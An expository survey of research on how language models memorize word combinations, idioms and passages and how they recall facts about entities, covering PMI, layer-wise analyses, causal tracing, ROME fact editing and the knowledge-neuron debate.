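# Memorized Word Combinations and Conceptual Knowledge in Language Models

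## Phrases, entities, facts and concepts

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could follow a given text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Developers train a model on very large collections of documents, adjusting its parameters (the network's internal numbers) so that the word that actually comes next in each document becomes more probable. During training, the model learns fixed phrases, facts and a good deal about how things in the world relate to each other. It expresses all of this as predictions of the next word, so an observer can infer little from a correct prediction about what produced it.

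Given the prompt "The capital of France is", any current model will continue with "Paris", and it could do so in at least three ways. It may have stored the sentence, which appears in countless web pages and schoolbooks, and complete it word by word, as people complete a proverb. It may instead rely on co-occurrence. "France", "capital" and "Paris" often appear in the same passages, so any text containing "France" and "capital" makes "Paris" likely. Or it may have stored a factual association, which links France to Paris through the relation "has as its capital". Such a link also works when the question is reworded, when it is reversed ("Which country has Paris as its capital?") and when the answer is only one step in a longer inference.

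Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, use the same sentence to distinguish co-occurrence from factual knowledge. A model that trains on it learns that "Paris" goes with "France" and "capital", but in their view this is still far from understanding that Paris is the capital. The difference can show in a model's answers. They cite earlier studies in which models named Toronto as the capital of Canada because the training text so often mentions the two together. For France, relying on co-occurrence happens to give the right answer. A model can also learn the string, the co-occurrence and the fact together, which is a large part of why they are hard to separate.

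### Words that keep company

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and a run of two is a bigram. Any such run counts, so most n-grams are of no interest. Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, counted the bigrams in four months of New York Times text, about 14 million words. The most frequent was "of the", with 80,871 occurrences. The first recognizable phrase was "New York", in fifteenth place.

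Two words co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of text, such as a window of five words or a whole document, even if other words stand between them, as with "doctor" and "nurse". A collocation is a word combination that appears more often than the frequencies of its individual words predict. Linguists usually require more than frequency. Manning and Schütze describe a collocation as a conventional way of saying something, with a meaning that its parts do not fully predict. English speakers say "strong tea" but not "powerful tea", although they would understand it. In a web search in March 1998, Manning and Schütze found 799 examples of "strong tea" and 17 of "powerful tea", and most of the 17 came from linguists writing about collocation. Idioms are the extreme case, as when "kick the bucket" means "die".

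The British linguist J. R. Firth introduced "collocation" as a technical term in 1951. Stubbs (2013) quotes the original definition, in which one of the meanings of "night" is its collocability with "dark". Firth's most famous line, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", appeared in 1957 and referred to the word "ass", as in "You silly ass!" Researchers in language technology have quoted the line ever since, usually without the passage that follows. In that passage, Firth distinguishes collocation from context, which includes "the whole conceptual meaning", and describes habitual collocations as "mere word accompaniment". Brunila and LaViolette (2022) argue in *What company do words keep?* that the field kept a narrow version of the theory. For Firth, analysis began with the situation in which people speak, including the objects around them and what they do.

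Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, turned the company of words into a number that a computer could calculate for tens of thousands of them. They took over a quantity from information theory that now goes by the name of pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

The fraction divides the probability of finding x and y together by what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently. A score of zero means the pair appears as often as chance predicts, and each additional point, or bit, means the fraction doubles.

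In an invented example, a corpus of 1,000,000 words contains "strong" 1,000 times, "tea" 250 times and "strong tea" 32 times. Then p(strong) is 0.001 and p(tea) is 0.00025. If the two words occurred independently, the probability of "strong tea" would be the product of these probabilities, 0.00000025, and we would expect 0.25 occurrences in the corpus. The observed probability is 0.000032, which is 128 times higher, so the pair scores log₂ 128 = 7 bits.

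Church and Hanks counted word pairs within a five-word window in news text. "Doctors" followed by "nurses" scored 10.7, "set" followed by "off" scored 6.2, and "set" followed by "about" scored slightly below zero. As a rough rule, pairs that scored above 3 tended to be interesting.

A word pair with a high mutual information score may interest a dictionary maker, but the score is no evidence of what the words mean. In the New York Times corpus, all 20 occurrences of "Ruhollah" came directly after "Ayatollah", which gives the pair 18.38 bits, the highest score in Manning and Schütze's list. A program that stored only this number could complete the name reliably but would contain no information about Iran or the man. Manning and Schütze also report a case where the wrong translation gets the higher score. In the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament, the English "house" scores higher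 with the French "communes" (4.2) than with its correct translation, "chambre" (4.1), because the phrase "House of Commons" comes up so often.

PMI also overrates pairs of rare words. If two words only ever appear together, their PMI is log₂ of 1/p(y), so the rarer they are, the higher they score. "Schwartz eschews" occurred once, by chance, in the first thousand documents of the corpus and scored 16.95 bits. In *Lexical Co-occurrence, Statistical Significance, and Word Association*, Chaudhari, Damani and Laxman (2010) compared several such measures on benchmark lists of related and unrelated words. They found that PMI did poorly even at detecting co-occurrence, its most common use.

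PMI scores do not measure whether a statement is true. If someone replaced every "The capital of France is Paris" in a corpus with "The capital of France is not Paris", "France" and "Paris" would occur exactly as often as before and still fall within five words of each other, so their score would barely change. Church and Hanks warned that their score takes "only distributional evidence into account". A language model is far more complex than a table of PMI scores, but it also learns from the distribution of words. How much it learns from that distribution beyond which words occur together is an empirical question.

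### Names, facts and concepts

An entity is a particular person, place, work or organization that a name refers to. Names and entities do not match one to one. "GE" and "General Electric Company" are two names for one firm, while "AMEX" can mean a stock exchange or a credit card company. Manning and Schütze note that computational work usually counts proper names as collocations, although such names differ a great deal from pairs like "strong tea".

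"Princess of Wales" is both a collocation and a reference to a person. Its three words appear together far more often than they would by chance, and a model can learn to put "Wales" after "Princess of" from that regularity alone. The phrase referred to Diana in the 1980s and has referred to Catherine since 2022. When the title passed to a new holder, the collocation stayed the same, but anything a model had stored about the title's holder went out of date.

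Researchers often write a fact about an entity as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (France, capital, Paris). A factual association is a stored link of this form that works across wordings and in inference. This differs from storing a sentence that states the fact, although a model can do both with the same passage. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tests for the two separately. To test verbatim memorization, it gives the model the first part of a training passage and checks whether the model reproduces the rest exactly. To test factual memorization, it asks questions about facts that the model has seen only in documents. The paper contrasts the phrase "The cat's out of the bag", which a model can store whole, with the fact that cats see better in the dark than humans, which should help with questions in any wording.

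Conceptual knowledge is broader than a single fact, because it is knowledge of a thing or a category that a model can use across wordings, tasks and inferences. Someone who has the concept of a capital knows roughly what capitals are for and could work out what would happen to the embassies if France moved its government to Lyon, which can't be looked up in a stored triple about Paris. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines a concept less strictly, as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. "Bank" as a financial institution qualifies, as distinct from the bank of a river. A model could represent a concept by this definition and still be unable to reason with it. The boundary between factual and conceptual knowledge is not sharp, because drawing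 even one inference from "Paris is the capital of France" takes some grasp of what a capital is.

### How a transformer arrives at the next word

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. Researchers also use the term "residual stream" for the vector as it moves through the layers.

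Each layer adds two things to the hidden states it receives. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) then processes every token's hidden state separately, without looking at the others. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the step as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. Because every layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, the final hidden state is a sum, and researchers can ask what each component put into it. Attention heads mainly move and combine information. MLP layers transform it, and studies have often found that they supply stored facts.

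For "The capital of France is", the model computes its prediction from the final hidden state at the last token, "is". That word by itself carries no information about France, so any information from "France" and "capital" that affects the prediction must reach the last position through attention heads. The model then converts the final hidden state there into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities, and "Paris" gets the highest probability. All three routes to the answer must use this mechanism, though not necessarily the same parts of it.

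Researchers often use ablation and probing to study what happens inside a model. Ablation means switching off or resetting part of a model and observing what changes. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, trained models further and then reset chosen layers to their earlier values, which removed what those layers had just learned. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the model's hidden states, such as whether a sentence is about a city. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes probing as a correlational method. Ablation comes closer to showing a cause because it changes the model itself.

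### Evidence of knowing the thing

The obvious way to test whether a model knows what a phrase refers to, and not just the phrase, is to vary the question in ways that should affect answers based on one kind of knowledge but not the other.

| Test | Stored string only | Co-occurrence only | Factual association |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| "The capital of France is not" | No stored continuation | Paris stays likely | Paris becomes less likely |
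| "Which country has Paris as its capital?" | No answer | France, if the training text also had the words in this order | France |
| "Which river runs through the capital of France?" | No answer | Probably the Seine, which appears near "France" and "river" | The Seine, given a second fact about Paris |

The last two rows show why Paris is a poor test, even though it is a good illustration. People have written so much about the city, in so many wordings and orders, that a model could pass almost any test about it using co-occurrence alone. Researchers therefore prefer rare facts, or invented ones such as Zhang and colleagues' "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", so that they can train the routes separately.

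Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, defined what it means for a model to have "encoded" a fact and to "know" it, and applied the definitions to 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model has encoded a fact if it produces the answer at least once when given the original article up to the point where the answer appears, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. To know the fact, the model must answer four questions, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse, with the questions in each pair worded differently. Passing requires getting more than half of the gradable attempts right.

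The same model scores very differently under the two standards. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer directly. An evaluator who tested only with the original passage would have concluded that these models knew nearly all the facts. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% on questions in the original direction and 74% on reverse questions.

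It is less clear what the gap consists of. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models contain the facts but have trouble retrieving them. Their best evidence is that when the models wrote out intermediate reasoning first, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded. It is not obvious that a stored string alone would allow this. They also point out that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. This second argument seems weaker, because the right option may be the name that appeared near the question's words in training, in which case the models could pick it from co-occurrence alone. Passing all four questions also does not establish everything in the definition of a factual association, because the test covers wording and direction but not negation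 or inference from several facts.

The wording of a question can matter more than these results suggest. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions close to the source text and natural rephrasings, and found no significant effect. But in *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on national capitals with a prompt that contradicted the memorized answer, and found that the phrasing of the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. The tasks and most of the models differ between the two studies. Still, a test with a single wording is weak evidence that a model will keep relying on what it has learned.

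Tests of this kind can show that a model has memorized only the phrase. They are less useful when a model passes all of them, because a model that has learned the fact may still complete the familiar sentence from the stored string. Determining whether it uses the fact or the string requires evidence from inside the network. If an ablation destroyed the exact completion but left the answers to reverse questions intact, the phrase and the fact would depend at least partly on different components.

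## How a language model completes a memorized phrase

To study how a model retrieves a stored string, researchers need strings that the model could hardly complete without having memorized them. Most text is unsuitable. A model that continues "to get there fast, you can take this" with "road" may have seen the sentence in training, or it may only have learned which words fit, and "train" would fit equally well. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) therefore used idioms in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* and set two criteria for choosing them.

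The first criterion is that the phrase has only one correct ending, whatever text comes before it. "Crying over spilt" has to end in "milk", although "wine" or "juice" would make just as much sense. The second is that nobody can shorten or change the prompt without making other endings possible. "It's raining cats and" meets the first criterion but not the second, because a model that had not been trained on the idiom could still produce "dogs", which often occurs with "cats". If a phrase meets both criteria and the model completes it correctly, the model has very probably stored it. The milk example is open to question, since "spilt" alone suggests "milk" to many English speakers.

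Haviv and colleagues therefore filtered the idioms they used. They collected English idioms from three datasets and a language-teaching website and discarded 55.7% of them, mostly because they had fewer than four words ("break a" can end in "promise" as easily as in "leg"). They also discarded idioms whose last word several language models could predict from a fragment of the prompt, such as "go back to the drawing board", or was too close in meaning to another word in the prompt. This left 814 idioms, including "make a mountain out of a molehill".

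### First the rank, then the probability

A transformer normally turns only its final hidden state into a prediction. Haviv and colleagues applied the same conversion after every layer:

p(ℓ) = softmax(E · h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is again the hidden state after layer ℓ. The matrix E converts it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a provisional prediction for each layer. At each layer, the researchers recorded the probability of the word that the model eventually chose and its rank among all tokens. They did this for two sizes each of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in masked words. GPT-2 medium completed 364 of the 814 idioms correctly. The researchers compared the idioms that each model completed correctly with those it got wrong and with Wikipedia snippets of the same length.

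For memorized idioms, the prediction formed in two phases. In GPT-2 large, the correct word rose from around rank 3,000 to near the top by layer 20, while its probability stayed below 0.1. Its probability then rose steeply in the remaining layers. In all four models, the final probability averaged above 0.6 for memorized idioms and about 0.2 for the other two groups, where the phases were less distinct. Part of that gap comes from the choice of material, because the probability isn't split among several words when a phrase has only one correct ending.

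Haviv and colleagues concluded that models retrieve memorized phrases in their early layers, and they tested this by ablation. They took 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium had memorized and set neurons in the MLP layers to zero, in up to three consecutive layers at a time. When they zeroed all but the ten most active neurons in a layer, the predicted word changed every time for the first layer and often for other early layers. The effect shrank quickly over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the same ablation seldom changed the word and mostly just lowered its probability. This evidence is limited because all 100 test phrases were memorized idioms, and zeroing most of an early layer might damage predictions of any kind.

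The researchers then repeated the layer-by-layer reading with factual statements such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French", taken from LAMA-UHN, a dataset that leaves out questions whose answers can be guessed from a name. GPT-2 medium completed 786 of 17,855 statements correctly. These completions showed the same two phases, with the probability rising fast from about layer 16. The one clear difference was that the probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues attribute this fall to competition from other correct continuations, because the model's top five words included more than one correct continuation in 82 of the 100 cases they inspected.

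They took the similarity as a sign that they had found a general profile of memory recall. It also means that this measure barely separates a stored phrase from a recalled fact. Models may retrieve both in the same way. But GPT-2 medium got only about 4% of the facts right, and it may have stored those few as sentences. Any confident prediction could also form in these two phases, whatever its source. The test used only one wording per statement, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

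### Idioms in newer models

Studies of newer models mostly examine where the figurative meaning appears once the model has read the whole idiom, rather than how the model completes the idiom. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A continuation like "old" or "sick" indicates the figurative reading, and "angry" or "mad" the literal one. Ablating the attention heads of layer 1 (counting from 0) at the idiom's words lowered the probability of figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones by 0.16. After layer 4, ablation had almost no effect. Early layers were also crucial in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models.

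Oh and colleagues included a control that the GPT-2 experiment lacked. They ran the same ablations on plain paraphrases, such as "He would die because he was so". Ablating the first layer's MLP impaired completion of the paraphrases as well as the idioms, which suggests that the large first-layer effect in GPT-2 had little to do with idioms. In the next layer, ablation impaired the idioms significantly more than the paraphrases, so some of the early processing does seem to be specific to idioms.

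In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) traced the steps in more detail for eight idioms in Google's Gemma 2-2B. Attention heads connected the idiom's words in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this processing took place at the idiom's last word. By layer 4, the hidden state at the end of "That was a piece of cake" had a similarity of about 0.6 to that of "That was easy", while variants such as "a slice of cake" stayed below 0.45.

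A few attention heads were involved in processing several idioms, most clearly one in layer 2. How much a head copies from an earlier word depends on that word's match score with the current word. In this head, "bucket" scored 72 with "kicked" but only 22 with "faced" and 10 with "missed". Gomes found no common direction that marks a word as part of an idiom. Each idiom has its own match within the shared head, as one would expect if the model had learned the phrases one by one. Similar words also match, since "buckets" and "pail" averaged 66 with "kicked", even though "kick the pail" doesn't mean "die". Eight idioms in one model are a small sample, and whether models understand idioms is a separate question, but both studies place the recognition of these phrases in the first few layers.

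### Neurons for words and word pairs

The early layers also store much shorter patterns. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded which inputs activated each MLP neuron in OPT, a family of Meta models with up to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of the network, they found neurons that respond almost exclusively to one to five particular tokens, usually variants of one word. The largest model had 5,351 of these token detectors, and the researchers found a similar pattern for sequences of two and three tokens.

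Single neurons can store collocations. One such neuron, a token detector, responds to "weather" and makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next word. Another responds to "school" and promotes "district". More than 80% of the token detectors also lower the score of the word that activated them, which helps turn a hidden state that represents the current word into one that predicts the next.

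In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for the smallest set of a model's parameters that could predict the next token from the current one alone, with nearly all other parameters set to zero. They measured success by correlating each token's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) with its surprisal under real bigram frequencies. In every model they tried, about 10 million parameters were enough for a correlation above 0.95. In Pythia 1B, an open research model, keeping 0.17% of the parameters outside the token embeddings gave a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model, which also uses the rest of the context.

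The first MLP layer held more of these parameters than any other part of the model. When Chang and Bergen removed them, the model only repeated one frequent token, while removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect. Zeroing the first MLP layer in GPT-2 therefore probably broke basic next-word prediction, and with it the model's ability to complete idioms. Bigrams cannot explain how the model completes idioms. In "make a mountain out of a", "molehill" cannot be predicted from the last word, so the model has to combine information from several earlier words. The largest model in the study had about one billion parameters, and it is unclear how well the 10 million figure holds for current models. Some newer designs move short patterns like these into a separate lookup table.

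### Bread and butter

Phrase memory can also be studied through fixed word order. "Butter and bread" is grammatical and means the same as "bread and butter", but English speakers rarely say it. When choosing an order, people rely partly on how often they have heard each one and partly on general preferences, such as putting short words before long ones. For rare pairs like "alibis and excuses", general preferences matter most.

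Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences in the Ordering*, tested whether language models do the same. For 594 English pairs they calculated

log [ P(A and B) / P(B and A) ]

from the probabilities that a model gave to the two orders. They then estimated how far this number depended on the share of each order in Google's n-gram corpus and how far on the general preferences. In all eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion, the observed share had a clear effect, which was stronger for frequent pairs. The general preferences had no detectable effect, even for rare pairs.

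So for these phrases the models appear to repeat what was in their training data. The experiment does not show that they lack general preferences, because most of the pairs were probably in that data. As Houghton and colleagues acknowledge, a model might have learned the general rules without using them for pairs that appeared in training. Testing whether it has learned them would require pairs that did not.

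*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to 75 pairs in eight languages and six newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models often predicted the more common order but were worse at matching how strongly usage favours it. In Indonesian and Turkish, for instance, many predictions favoured the right order by the wrong amount.

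In Qwen3-4B, a probe could partly read this strength from a middle layer, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The researchers tested the probe only on pairs absent from its training data in every language, so it must have picked up something that different pairs share. When they shifted the hidden states along the probe's direction, the model's preference between the two orders could weaken, whichever order it had preferred. This is compatible with the English results, because a model can represent how fixed a phrase is without having a rule for which word goes first.

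### What makes a longer passage stick

Verbatim memorization of longer passages is easier to measure because researchers can use a passage's opening as the prompt, as *FICTIONALQA* does. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) lists three established causes of greater verbatim reproduction: more copies of the passage in the training data, a larger model and a longer prompt.

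A model can be much more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs many times in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports how often an open model called Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens of a passage. The rate was 0.9% for passages that occurred once in the training data, 1.1% for two to nine occurrences and 48.5% for ten or more. The last group contained only 26 prompts, so 48.5% is a rough estimate.

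Such counts don't show whether repetition causes memorization, because the texts that people copy most often, such as standard notices, may also be easy to learn. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, settled this by experiment. They trained models with one and eight billion parameters and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, choosing at random how many times each text appeared (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). Memorization depended on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies had a weaker effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion.

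Wei and colleagues also found that models could forget a text if it stopped appearing during training. This seems to conflict with *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which finds that much of the memorization in Pythia models happens early in training. Repetition would preserve a passage with many copies, but it can hardly explain the memorized sequences that occur only once.

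*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes research in which even heavily altered versions of a passage helped a model memorize it, mainly through the words they had in common. But the prompt has to be close to the original. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted, deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens in the prompts for about 10,000 Pythia training sequences. They scored each output from 0 to 1 by how many of the original's two-token sequences it contained. The score fell by 0.6 for memorized sequences and by 0.01 for the rest, whose scores were already too low to fall much.

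About 79% of the memorized sequences had low redundancy, meaning that few of their tokens could be predicted from the others. These sequences were about twice as fragile as the redundant ones. These figures suggest the opposite of the paper's abstract, which concludes that redundant content is both more memorable and more fragile.

A model can also reproduce predictable text without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running the same test on Wikipedia text written after a model's training. OLMo 2 32B, an open model, exactly reproduced ten-token endings for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and 1.8% of those it had not, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was prediction. The idioms in the GPT-2 study were mostly shorter than ten tokens and had no such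 comparison group, so the case that the model had stored them depends on the two criteria and the filters.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, built the comparison into the definition of memorization. They compare a model that trains on a string with one that trains on everything else, and define

memorization = (L* − L) / L*

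where L is the loss (prediction error) on the string after training on it, and L* is the lowest loss that the other model ever reaches on it. Memorization begins when L drops below L*. If L* is 0.5 and L falls to 0.2, the score is 0.6.

This definition can reverse the order in which frequent and rare strings count as memorized. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on artificial languages with known grammars and followed three strings. Under a fixed loss threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 epochs (passes through the data), and the rarest last, after 12. Under this definition, it memorized the rarest first. The frequent string followed the same rules as many others, so a model could predict it well without training on it.

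The *Hubble* results still hold because the number of copies of each text was random, and so independent of how typical the text was. In ordinary training data, more typical texts can also have more copies, so a common phrase may be easy to complete partly because much other text resembles it. Even in the artificial languages, the models had already memorized some training strings by the time they were best at predicting new ones.

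## How a language model recalls a fact about an entity

To continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to connect information about the company with information about ownership. The idiom study examined GPT-2 layer by layer, but only at the last position, where memorized phrases and recalled facts looked much alike. Studies of factual recall also examine the earlier positions where the entity's name appears.

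These studies have led to a standard account of recall. In the early layers, the model merges the tokens of a name into one representation at the name's last token, and MLP layers add attributes of the entity to the hidden state there. The words expressing the relation ("is owned by") shape the hidden state at the final position. Attention heads then use that state to extract the matching attribute from the name. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out much of this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, an open model with 28, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly.

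### From "Wales" to Diana

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed a way to put a hidden state into words. They run a model on a name and copy the hidden state at the name's last token after a given layer. Then they run the model again on a list of names with short descriptions, which ends in a placeholder, "x". At the same layer, they replace the hidden state of "x" with the copied one, and the model then describes whatever that state represents.

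They applied this to "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. The copied state always came from the last word, "Wales". After layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom, and after layer 3 a country in Europe. After layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and after layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. It described Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles, only after layer 6. For "Alexander the Great", the descriptions similarly went from Great Britain to the Great Depression to Alexander. In both cases the state seems to incorporate the earlier words of the name gradually, representing other familiar phrases along the way.

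These examples are hand-picked. In a larger test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the model's descriptions of 200 very popular and 200 obscure entities with Wikipedia's. The similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, perhaps because traces of the placeholder interfered. It was much lower for obscure entities. The second run can also add information, since later layers could supply Diana's dates once the copied state identifies her. The example therefore shows roughly when the model has determined whom the name refers to, but not where it stores facts about her.

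Idioms in Gemma 2-2B took on their figurative meaning at a similar depth, also at the last word. Recognizing a name and recognizing a fixed phrase may be much the same operation. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, take the Diana example as evidence that models use several layers to rebuild what a lookup table could supply at once. The example doesn't show that a lookup would be enough. Their proposed lookup spans at most three tokens, which covers "Princess of Wales" but not the full name.

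### Adding attributes and extracting one

Geva and colleagues studied what the model adds to a name by turning the hidden state at the name's last token into word scores, as in the idiom study, and looking at the top 50 words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The researchers then measured the share of the 50 words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. In GPT-2 XL, the average of the name's initial token vectors gave 4.1%. Most of the added words depend on the early MLP layers, since zeroing the MLP updates in ten consecutive early layers reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

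It is less clear that these words represent facts. A word counts as an attribute if it appears in text about the entity, so the test measures co-occurrence. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A hidden state like this may hold a collection of associated words, from which the model still has to select the one with the right relation to the name.

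Geva and colleagues studied that step by preventing the last position from attending to chosen words, over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. So the last position receives information about the relation first and information from the name later.

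For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the update from at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In the name's own hidden state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average just before an attention layer extracted it, so the attention heads do more than copy the most prominent word. Some heads also seem to store associations. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the parameters of a single head linked a token of the name directly to the answer, though such a link may only reflect a learned co-occurrence.

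Another limitation is that the researchers selected prompts by whether the model answered correctly. A model can get an answer right from a surface cue, such as an Italian-sounding name, so these averages may mix recall with guessing.

### Restoring one state at a time

Much of this account goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who introduced a method called causal tracing. It requires three runs of the model on the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. In the last run they keep the noise but restore one hidden state to its clean value. The effect of that state is

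indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.401, that state would have an indirect effect of 0.4.

Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the name's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more than the MLPs.

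Meng and colleagues also checked whether the early states work through the MLP layers by restoring a clean state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring those in higher layers still did. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the entity and that attention copies them to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues later gave a larger role to the lower MLP layers and found that the attention heads did more than copy.

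### Rewriting a fact in one layer

If an MLP layer stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, changing that layer should change the model's answer. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treat the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. The key k\* is the layer's internal activation at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over a set of short random contexts. The value v\* is an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with the new answer, say "Paris". The search for it also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains the same kind of thing. The edit is then

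W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarizes, from a sample of Wikipedia text, which keys the layer normally receives. Multiplying W_new by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v\*. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix. A key at right angles to k\* then produces the same output as before, and the output for any other key changes in proportion to its overlap with k\*. This is why the edit can affect the Space Needle without disturbing most other names.

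Meng and colleagues evaluated the method on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements with rephrasings and related prompts. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar entities that should keep the original answer, the model preferred the correct answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary further training inserted the new facts into GPT-J as well as this method did, but the model then preferred the correct answer for only 10.3% of the similar entities.

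Some edits also changed what the model wrote on related matters. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine and a collaborator of the physician Joseph Lister. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. The details about Curie were made up, but they fitted his new profession. A stored sentence alone would not explain that. A later method, MEMIT, can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023).

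### A neuron for "these" and "those"

The strongest challenge to this view of MLP layers comes from Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*. The thesis in the title holds that models recall facts through their MLP weights. In its strongest form, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022, a fact depends on just two to five "knowledge neurons". To find them, researchers give each neuron a score:

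α = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(γw̄)/∂w dγ

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P is the probability of the correct answer at a given activation. The integral adds up how this probability responds as the activation rises from zero to w̄. Neurons that score highly across many prompts for the same fact count as that fact's knowledge neurons.

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. Using 1,000 sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", they found that whether BERT predicted a singular or plural determiner depended on two neurons. One was active for "this" and "that", the other for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which the search had not included. The grammar neurons were as concentrated as the fact neurons and lay in the same upper layers.

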